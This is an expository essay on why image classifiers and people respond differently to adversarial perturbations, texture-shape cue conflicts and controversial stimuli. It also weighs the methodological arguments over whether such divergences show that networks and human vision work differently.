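A feature can be useful for one way of learning and nearly useless for another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and used them to train other kinds of network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a classifier trained on non-robust features reached 65% of the accuracy it had with ordinary pictures. When a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, was trained on non-robust features, its activations supported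 only 14% of its usual accuracy. With robust features, the figures were 88% for the classifier and 86% for the diffusion model.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the features came from classifiers, and diffusion models may have fragile features of their own. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks that had learned in different ways. If that extends to people, perturbations computed from classifiers would have little effect on them even if people had comparable weaknesses.

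*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a 2021 paper, proposes another possibility, that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would fit the timed and untimed experiments in which perturbations from standard networks slightly biased people towards the intended category. People may use some of the same patterns as the networks but give them much less weight.

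A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 other features. In an ordinary picture, two of these might be active at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the cat score, and the network can learn a threshold that cancels this. An attack that raises all 50 by just 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the cat score.

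*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this interference as an alternative to both earlier views. Experiments on toy models and vision transformers in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) showed that overlap between features is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. On this account, the attacked features may be ones that people use, because the weakness lies in how the network packs them together.

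### A cat with an elephant's skin

Texture is a more familiar kind of pattern, and people can see it well. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks rely on texture more than people do. In their earlier tests with silhouettes and edge drawings, which lack texture, networks did much worse than people. This suggested that networks do rely on texture more, but they had never trained on drawings, so unfamiliarity could also explain the results.

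The researchers therefore made cue-conflict pictures, in which shape and texture indicate different categories. One, for example, had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. The 1,280 pictures combined objects and textures that all four tested networks had classified correctly when shown separately. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among sixteen categories. In the instructions, the researchers told them that there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture.

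The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias counts only the answers that match a picture's shape or texture category. If an observer gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 600 that match neither, the shape bias is 75%, although the observer chose the shape category on only 30% of trials. This matters because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

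People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' scores were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the training pictures were responsible by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Training ResNet-50 on these pictures, with no change to its design, raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion tested, including noise and low contrast, but not under blur.

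A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% when it was trained and tested on repainted pictures. If small patches of ordinary pictures predict the label this well, standard training does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds:

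- The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of outline.
- It covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

The icons could have inflated people's score, but they can't explain why the networks scored low. The covered background is a weaker objection, since people saw the same pictures and still answered by shape. A more general problem is that a preference between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much an observer needs either one.

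Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened or removed one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from category names, rather than icons, or pressed a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

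| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small pieces of an image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and have no built-in texture bias.

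The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the two treatments differ in strength. In the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a set of test pictures, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. Stronger smoothing might have lowered ResNet-50's accuracy much further. The researchers also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

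Comparing observers within a column avoids the problem that the image changes differ in strength. Smoothing texture reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20%. The network therefore still relied on fine surface detail more than people did, even if it relied on local shape more than on texture.

Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues disagree partly because they define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of small bottles as a texture, because its statistics are the same across the whole picture, while Burgert and colleagues would call each bottle's outline local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with networks that rely on small pieces of an image and neglect how the pieces fit together. Both also show that training can change this without a new network design.

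CLIP came closest to people in all four columns. Burgert and colleagues didn't test vision-language models that reply in words. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that people were often more accurate on strongly blurred pictures than the tested models were. Blur removes fine detail but leaves the overall layout, so observers who use whole shapes should do best on these pictures.

### Texture categories that networks don't recover

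If networks rely heavily on texture, they might at least sort textures as people do. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped" and "scaly".

They described each picture by its Gram matrix, a table of how strongly a layer's filters respond together:

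Gᵢⱼ = sum over positions m of Fᵢₘ · Fⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the response of filter i at position m. If one filter responds with (1, 0, 2) at three positions and another with (3, 1, 1), their entry in the table is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both filters doesn't change this sum, so the table records which features occur together but not where.

A clustering program then sorted the tables into 47 groups without seeing the human labels. Perfect agreement with people's categories would give log₂ 47 (about 5.5) bits of information. The best layers of the twelve networks reached at most about 2.7 bits.

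Networks that scored higher on Brain-Score were no better at this (correlation −0.13), but with only twelve networks, the true correlation could be from about −0.7 to 0.5. The low information scores may also reflect the clustering method or the Gram matrix, which leaves out much of what the network computes.

The result also matters for the cue-conflict pictures. The style transfer that produced them also matches Gram matrices from a network, so their "texture" is texture as a network measures it. People may have chosen the shape partly because the transferred surface was harder for them to recognize as elephant skin than it was for the networks.

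De Paolis and colleagues also cite earlier work that found both shape and texture information in networks' inner layers. On that evidence, the bias arises mostly at the final stage, where the network learns which information to use for its answer.

### Where on the picture an attack falls

Another explanation is that networks and people rely on different parts of an image. If a network bases its answer on grass or other background, an attack on those pixels can change the answer without altering anything people look at. Linsley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial alignment* by comparing successful attacks with maps of the image regions that people find most useful for recognising each object.

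The smallest attack that altered a network's answer was larger for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, so by the usual measure these networks were more robust. But the locations of the changes matched the human maps less well. The more accurate networks had apparently come to depend on parts of the picture that people find less useful.

Linsley and colleagues then used a training method called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network when the pixels that most influence its answer differ from those on the human map. Attacks on the resulting networks had to be larger to succeed and fell more often on regions that people use. This is better evidence than the trend across existing networks, which also differ in size, design and training data.

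People and a network can rely on the same part of an image but use different features there. A faint speckle on a cat's face can change a network's answer without changing what people see. An attack on the face could also make people err by covering it, as may have happened in the timed experiment with flipped perturbations. To show that harmonised networks share people's features, experimenters would need to find that attacks on these networks move people's answers towards the attack's target, as perturbations from adversarially trained networks do.

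### Knowing what a category looks like

The remaining explanation is that people have some model of how images arise. As Nguyen and colleagues pointed out about fooling images, a classifier learns only p(y | x). A generative model learns p(x | y), how likely a given picture is for each category, and can work back to the label. If all categories are equally common,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) / (sum of p(x | k) over all categories k)

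Suppose the probability of a picture of static is 10⁻⁵⁰ if it shows a baseball and 10⁻⁵⁵ if it shows any one of 999 other things. The formula gives "baseball" a probability of 99%. A classifier outputs only that 99%, but a generative model also computes the 10⁻⁵⁰. If real photographs of baseballs typically score 10⁻²⁰, the generative model can reject the picture as unlike any baseball.

If this account is right, classifiers should be most unlike people on pictures far from any photograph, and generative models should be more like people there. The most direct support comes from Golan and colleagues' controversial stimuli, on which models with a generative component best predicted people's ratings. Li and colleagues' results also fit, since a diffusion model gained little from the non-robust features that helped a classifier.

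Generative training isn't enough by itself. In Golan and colleagues' second experiment, the simplest generative model came last. Li and colleagues also found that diffusion models and other networks that learn without labels had hardly any robustness when trained on the supposedly robust pictures. However, Li and colleagues classified pictures with a linear layer on top of the learned activations, rather than by calculating how likely each picture is under each category.

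CLIP is harder to reconcile with the generative explanation. It learns only to match pictures with captions, not to produce pictures, yet it scores almost as well as people in Burgert and colleagues' test. That test uses ordinary photographs with one cue removed, which may be too similar to CLIP's training pictures to reveal how it differs from people. A classifier with no generative part would be stronger evidence against the explanation if it predicted people's ratings of controversial stimuli as well as people predict one another's, but no tested model has done that.

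People can name objects after a brief masked glance, which is evidence against the brain running a slow search like the one the ABS model runs for each digit. But this speed is compatible with the brain using knowledge of how objects look in a single quick pass.

### Which explanations can hold together

Fragile features explain some perturbations, and bugs explain others. Ilyas and colleagues produced the first kind and Nakkiran produced the second, both from the same type of network. Superposition could also produce some of the perturbations that look like bugs, but nobody has measured how many.

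Disagreement remains over texture. The claim that ordinary training leads convolutional networks to rely on local detail fits both the cue-conflict and the cue-removal results. It is also a special case of the idea that networks use whatever predicts the label. A fixed preference for texture seems unlikely, because training on different pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%.

But texture can't explain all the differences that fragile features can. Training on repainted pictures made networks rely more on shape, but it had no detectable effect on how well people recognised the networks' metamers. People can also see a texture and choose to ignore it, whereas they hardly notice a perturbation of two grey levels.

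Knowing the location of an attack adds to these accounts but doesn't replace them, because it doesn't show which pattern in that place the network uses. It also explains little about fooling images, which contain no object to look at. The generative explanation accounts for those images most naturally, but unlike the fragile-features explanation, it doesn't predict which small perturbations will transfer from one classifier to another.

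None of the four explains why people give so little weight to patterns that are useful for classification. The eye may not detect these patterns well enough, or they may stop being useful when the viewer moves or the light changes. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a useful feature only has to predict the labels in a given set of pictures, and people did not learn to see from labelled photographs.

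## What a divergence does and does not prove

Fragile features, texture, location and missing generative knowledge are all proposed explanations for a difference in how networks and people see. But the experiments record only a difference in how they respond to images. Getting from one to the other takes an argument:

1. People and the network respond differently to this image.
2. The difference doesn't come from the test.
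3. Systems that see alike would respond alike in a fair test.
4. So people and the network don't see alike.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Whether the responses really differ

Researchers have sometimes assumed the first premise without checking it. For several years they called fooling images unrecognisable without properly testing whether people could recognise them. The size of the disagreement between networks and people still depends on the measure used.

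Two observers may also give different first answers but similar second ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions a picture that combines a teapot with a golf ball. Many networks answer "golf ball" and people answer "teapot", but people would presumably rank "golf ball" highly as well. One visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble" without seeing it differently. This explanation doesn't apply to a network that labels bananas "crocodile".

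People also disagree with one another. In one well-known photograph, a dress looks black and blue to some people and white and gold to others. A single person's answer therefore can't establish the first premise, which requires the network to differ from people by more than people differ among themselves.

### Performance and competence

Firestone's main concern is the second premise. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies who drop their toys may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised.

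A network and a person can also perform differently because a test limits them in different ways. Firestone proposes three remedies:

- **Give the network human limits.** A network receives every value in the image file, but people see the picture on a screen, through eyes that are sharp only near the point of gaze. Some perturbations are too small to change any value on an 8-bit screen, so people never have a chance to see them.
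- **Give people the network's limits.** People should choose from the same labels as the network, and see the picture only briefly if the network processes it in a single pass.
- **Match the task, even if that requires different pictures.** People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch, but their accuracy collapses when the patch shrinks slightly further. Networks' accuracy on the same patches fell gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference. But the researchers had selected those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed just as abruptly.

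Firestone accepts that the network and people needed different patches because different features are useful to each. He considers this a smaller difference than the original one.

These adjustments can also produce agreement that means little. In the fooling-image experiments, people's agreement with the network depended heavily on which wrong labels they could choose. Firestone also attributes much of the perturbations' effect on people in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment to the simulated retina, although later experiments found no reliably strong benefit from it.

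A comparison can also be unfair because it scores a nonhuman system against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias that Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. For example, people mislabel some unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, so assuming a human score of 100% would exaggerate the gap between people and a network.

Some differences remain after all these checks. Firestone's example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on abstract visual puzzles. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The shapes were easy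 to see, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so the test itself probably does not explain the difference. The result applies only to networks of that kind.

### Searching without gradients

Even if an experimenter matches viewing time, labels and eyesight, one inequality remains, because the experimenter can use a network's gradients to search for images that fool it but cannot do the same with a brain. People may therefore appear more robust only because the search for images that fool them was worse.

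An unsuccessful search is strong evidence that no perturbation within the budget would fool people only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 50% chance that such a perturbation exists. If the search would find an existing one 95% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that probability to about 5%. If the search relies on a substitute network and would find one only 10% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability only to about 47%.

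An experiment can show that one particular perturbation misleads a network and not people, but it is much harder to support the claim that no perturbation of that size would mislead people. Guo and colleagues' work on macaques suggests that this difficulty matters in practice. Their smallest perturbations affected the neurons much more once new recordings had improved the substitute network.

### Alike in answers, features or mechanism

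Whether the third premise is true depends on what "see alike" means. If it means giving the same answers, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion only repeats that the answers to this image differ.

Two observers who use the same features can still disagree about a picture if they weight those features differently, so a divergence alone doesn't prove that they use different features. Suppose both use shape s and texture t. One answers "cat" when 2s + t is above 0, and the other when s + 2t is above 0. For a picture with s = 1 and t = −1, the first total is 1 and the second is −1, so only the first observer answers "cat". People and standard networks may differ partly in this way, since perturbations designed to change such networks' answers also bias people's answers slightly.

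Some of Crawford and colleagues' perturbations fooled one ResNet-50 but had little effect on copies trained from different starting weights. If a single image that divides two systems proved that they use different mechanisms, it would prove this of those nearly identical networks too. Such an image may reveal only a chance feature of one training run.

A divergence in a trained network also may not show the limits of what its design can learn. Firestone argues that convolutional networks could classify by shape all along, since training on repainted pictures made them do so. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that counts against this. People and networks learned categories of invented objects that differed in shape and in one other cue, such as the colour of a segment. People relied on shape and couldn't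 learn some of the other cues, while networks relied on the other cues, even after earlier training had taught them to use shape and even when the researchers froze 49 of ResNet-50's 50 layers. Training can change how a network classifies one set of pictures without making it rely on the same cues as people when it learns something new.

### From good predictions to a shared mechanism

Bowers and colleagues mainly question the opposite inference, that a network works like human vision because it agrees with people. A digital clock perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands, but the two work in completely different ways. Similarly, a network could predict people's answers or brain activity for reasons unrelated to how human vision works.

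A prediction-based study measures how well a network predicts responses to a varied set of pictures. A controlled experiment changes one thing, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings, and tests whether the change affects the network and people in the same way. Brain-Score includes human data from Geirhos and colleagues' controlled experiments but averages the results across conditions, so the score doesn't show whether a network responded to each change as people did.

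High scores can be misleading in representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare networks with brains. Researchers measure how far apart each system's activations are for every pair of pictures, then correlate the two lists of distances. If the distances in the brain are 1 for dog and wolf, 5 for dog and truck, and 6 for wolf and truck, a network with distances of 10, 50 and 60 gets a perfect score. A network that responded only to the position of a dot in each picture, and not to the objects, could also get a perfect score if the dots' positions were 1, 5 and 6 centimetres apart for the same pairs.

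In simulations published in 2022, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that revealed the category, and trained a network on the results. When the distances between the patches' positions mirrored the distances between categories in macaque IT cortex, the network's similarity score was about as high as that of networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the photographs without patches. Other positions lowered the score.

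The scores can also depend on which data researchers use. Brain-Score had two benchmarks for the primary visual cortex, and the correlation between networks' scores on them was only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on one benchmark and outside the top 110 on the other.

Adversarial images as a group don't demonstrate a single profound difference between networks and people. People sometimes choose the network's label for a fooling image more often than chance, and perturbations from adversarially trained networks strongly change what people report. Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks explain almost no findings from psychology and aren't good models of human object recognition, and they present adversarial images as dramatic evidence of a "profound difference". That claim needs the same controls that they demand for claims of similarity.

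### Replies from other vision scientists

In *Let's move forward*, a commentary published with the article, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model. They argue that a model of vision should be able to take any image as input, and that experiments with hand-made stimuli cover almost none of the possible images. They were also turning the psychological findings into Brain-Score benchmarks. On the first benchmark, which tests how people use the overall arrangement of a shape, some networks already scored within the human noise ceiling. Two of the other studies that Bowers and colleagues cited had tested networks without collecting human data for comparison.

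In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023), Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that the failure of one neural network refutes only that network, not the whole approach, because neural networks can in principle carry out any computation. They consider failures such as texture bias useful because they have led to new training methods. They also favor using both benchmarks and controlled experiments, since a good model should account for both kinds of data.

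The commentary *A deep new look at color* (de Vries, Flachot and colleagues, 2023) replies that some researchers already run controlled experiments on networks. Its authors found human-like colour categories in a network trained to recognise objects but not in one trained to distinguish natural from artificial scenes, which suggests that learning about objects shapes the categories.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answer that they never proposed abandoning neural networks, and they deny that a useful model has to accept photographs. The model JIM recognises only simple line drawings, but it accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged. They point out that in de Vries and colleagues' study an untrained network also showed some colour-category effects, which weakens the case that training on objects produces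 them. The original study behind the shape benchmark had found that all four of its networks failed to match people. Bowers and colleagues welcome such benchmarks if the scores reflect the effect of each manipulation and not just overall accuracy.

Bowers and colleagues are right that the replies from DiCarlo's and Golan's groups don't solve the problem of confounds, such as the pixel patches, that can raise a score. But a model like JIM can't replace networks in the experiments on dividing images, because it doesn't accept photographs and so can't be used to compute a perturbation or metamer of one. Golan, Taylor and colleagues' point limits what a dividing image can refute, and so do the near-identical copies of ResNet-50.

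### Tests that could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) applies a weak version of this requirement to comparisons between networks and people. Under this version, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

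Her example is an experiment in which people and networks learn categories of objects made of several parts. During training, the objects can be sorted either by their parts or by how the parts are arranged. If the test objects can also be sorted either way, a network that uses only the parts and a person who uses the arrangement can both score 100%, so the test cannot distinguish them. A severe test keeps the parts but moves one from above another to below it. People then usually put the object in a different category, while the network's answer stays the same.

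Bowers and colleagues had complained that journals and conferences undervalue such "negative" results. Mayo suggests calling them "falsifying" results. In statistics, a null result usually means only that a study didn't find enough evidence of an effect, whereas this experiment contradicts the claim that the network and people use the same information.

In his reply to the post, Bowers reports some progress, including a Brain-Score competition for benchmarks that make models fail, but says that reviewers still prefer findings of similarity. He also describes tests of Centaur, a model of human behaviour. Centaur predicted withheld data better than cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments, yet it could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. Bowers gives only his side of why his papers were rejected, but the digit test shows that a model can predict people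 well in many experiments and still lack a basic human limit.

Claims that networks and people see images differently also need severe tests. If a search has only a 10% chance of finding a perturbation that fools people when one exists, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

### How often the best-fitting model is the right one

Many comparisons adjust each network to human data before scoring it. This is reasonable because a network may contain the right features but give them the wrong weights. But the adjustment can also hide differences between networks. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this happens, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer.

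They used the odd-one-out task and about 4.5 million human judgements on 1,854 photographs of objects. For each of 20 networks, they collected the final activations in a table X and multiplied it by a table of adjustable weights W. The similarities between all pairs of pictures are then

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

As before, the odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. W can change which picture that is. Suppose three pictures have shape and texture values of A = (1, 3), B = (1, −3) and C = (−1, 3). Their similarities are −8 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and −10 for B and C, so B, which has a different texture, is the odd one out. If W multiplies shape by 5, the similarities become 16, −16 and −34, and C, which has a different shape, is the odd one out. A network that mostly used texture now gives the same answer as someone who judges by shape.

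Avitan and Golan ran each simulation as follows:

1. Fit W for one of the 20 networks to the human judgements.
2. Adjust the randomness of its answers to match people's. (Predicting a person's choice from everyone else's most common choice works 67.8% of the time.)
3. Use this network to generate artificial judgements.
4. Fit all 20 networks to these judgements from scratch, including the one that generated them.
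5. Test them on new pictures and see which predicts the artificial judgements best.

If the method works, the network that generated the data should rank first. For each amount of data, the procedure was repeated 30 times per network, for a total of 600 runs.

| Artificial judgements used for fitting | How often the right network won (5% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
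| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

Networks with more activations have more weights to adjust, but giving every network the same number didn't help. With 30 networks to choose from, the method picked the right one only about 70% of the time, even with 4.2 million judgements. On the broader question of whether the data came from a convolutional network or a vision transformer, it was right only 70.3% of the time.

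One version of CLIP was often misidentified as the source of data that another network had generated. If a network's similarities were among those that changed most during the first fitting, other networks tended to predict its data better than it did. A less flexible W made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted human judgements less well.

These percentages apply to one task and one set of networks. Avitan and Golan say they can't infer how serious the problem is for brain recordings, where researchers often fit networks in a similar way. Measures that involve no such fitting, such as error consistency, avoid this problem. The simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the right model was always among the candidates, which is almost certainly not the case with real people. Among other remedies, Avitan and Golan recommend testing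 on pictures chosen to make the models disagree, such as controversial stimuli.

### One image or several methods

A single image that people and a network see differently can refute a claim about all images. If a perturbation that people can't see changes a network's answer, the network doesn't always give the same answer to pictures that look identical to people. If people read an altered digit as a new digit, changes within the size limit used for that alteration don't always preserve the correct label. A controversial stimulus, which is an image that two models classify differently, can count against at least one of them. These conclusions require enough human answers to rule out chance, and each applies to the particular trained network tested.

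One image can't show how often a network and people disagree, which features cause the disagreement, or whether another copy of the network would respond the same way. Answering these questions takes many images and more than one method. For example, tests with cue-conflict images and tests with cue-removal images both provide evidence that standard convolutional networks rely on local detail more than people do. The two methods have different flaws, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

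Showing that a network sees as people do also takes several methods, because a network can pass one test and fail another. CLIP came closest to people in the 2021 benchmark of error consistency and in the cue-removal test, yet people couldn't recognise its late-stage metamers. A high brain-prediction score doesn't guarantee recognisable metamers either.

Good evidence that a network and people use the same features would therefore have to show that the network makes similar errors on the same pictures, responds similarly to controlled changes, produces metamers that people can recognise, and predicts people's answers to controversial stimuli up to the noise ceiling. A network could meet all these conditions and still compute its answers differently from the brain. Testing for a shared mechanism would also require evidence about the steps between image and answer, such as whether interfering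 with corresponding stages in the network and the brain changes their answers in the same way.
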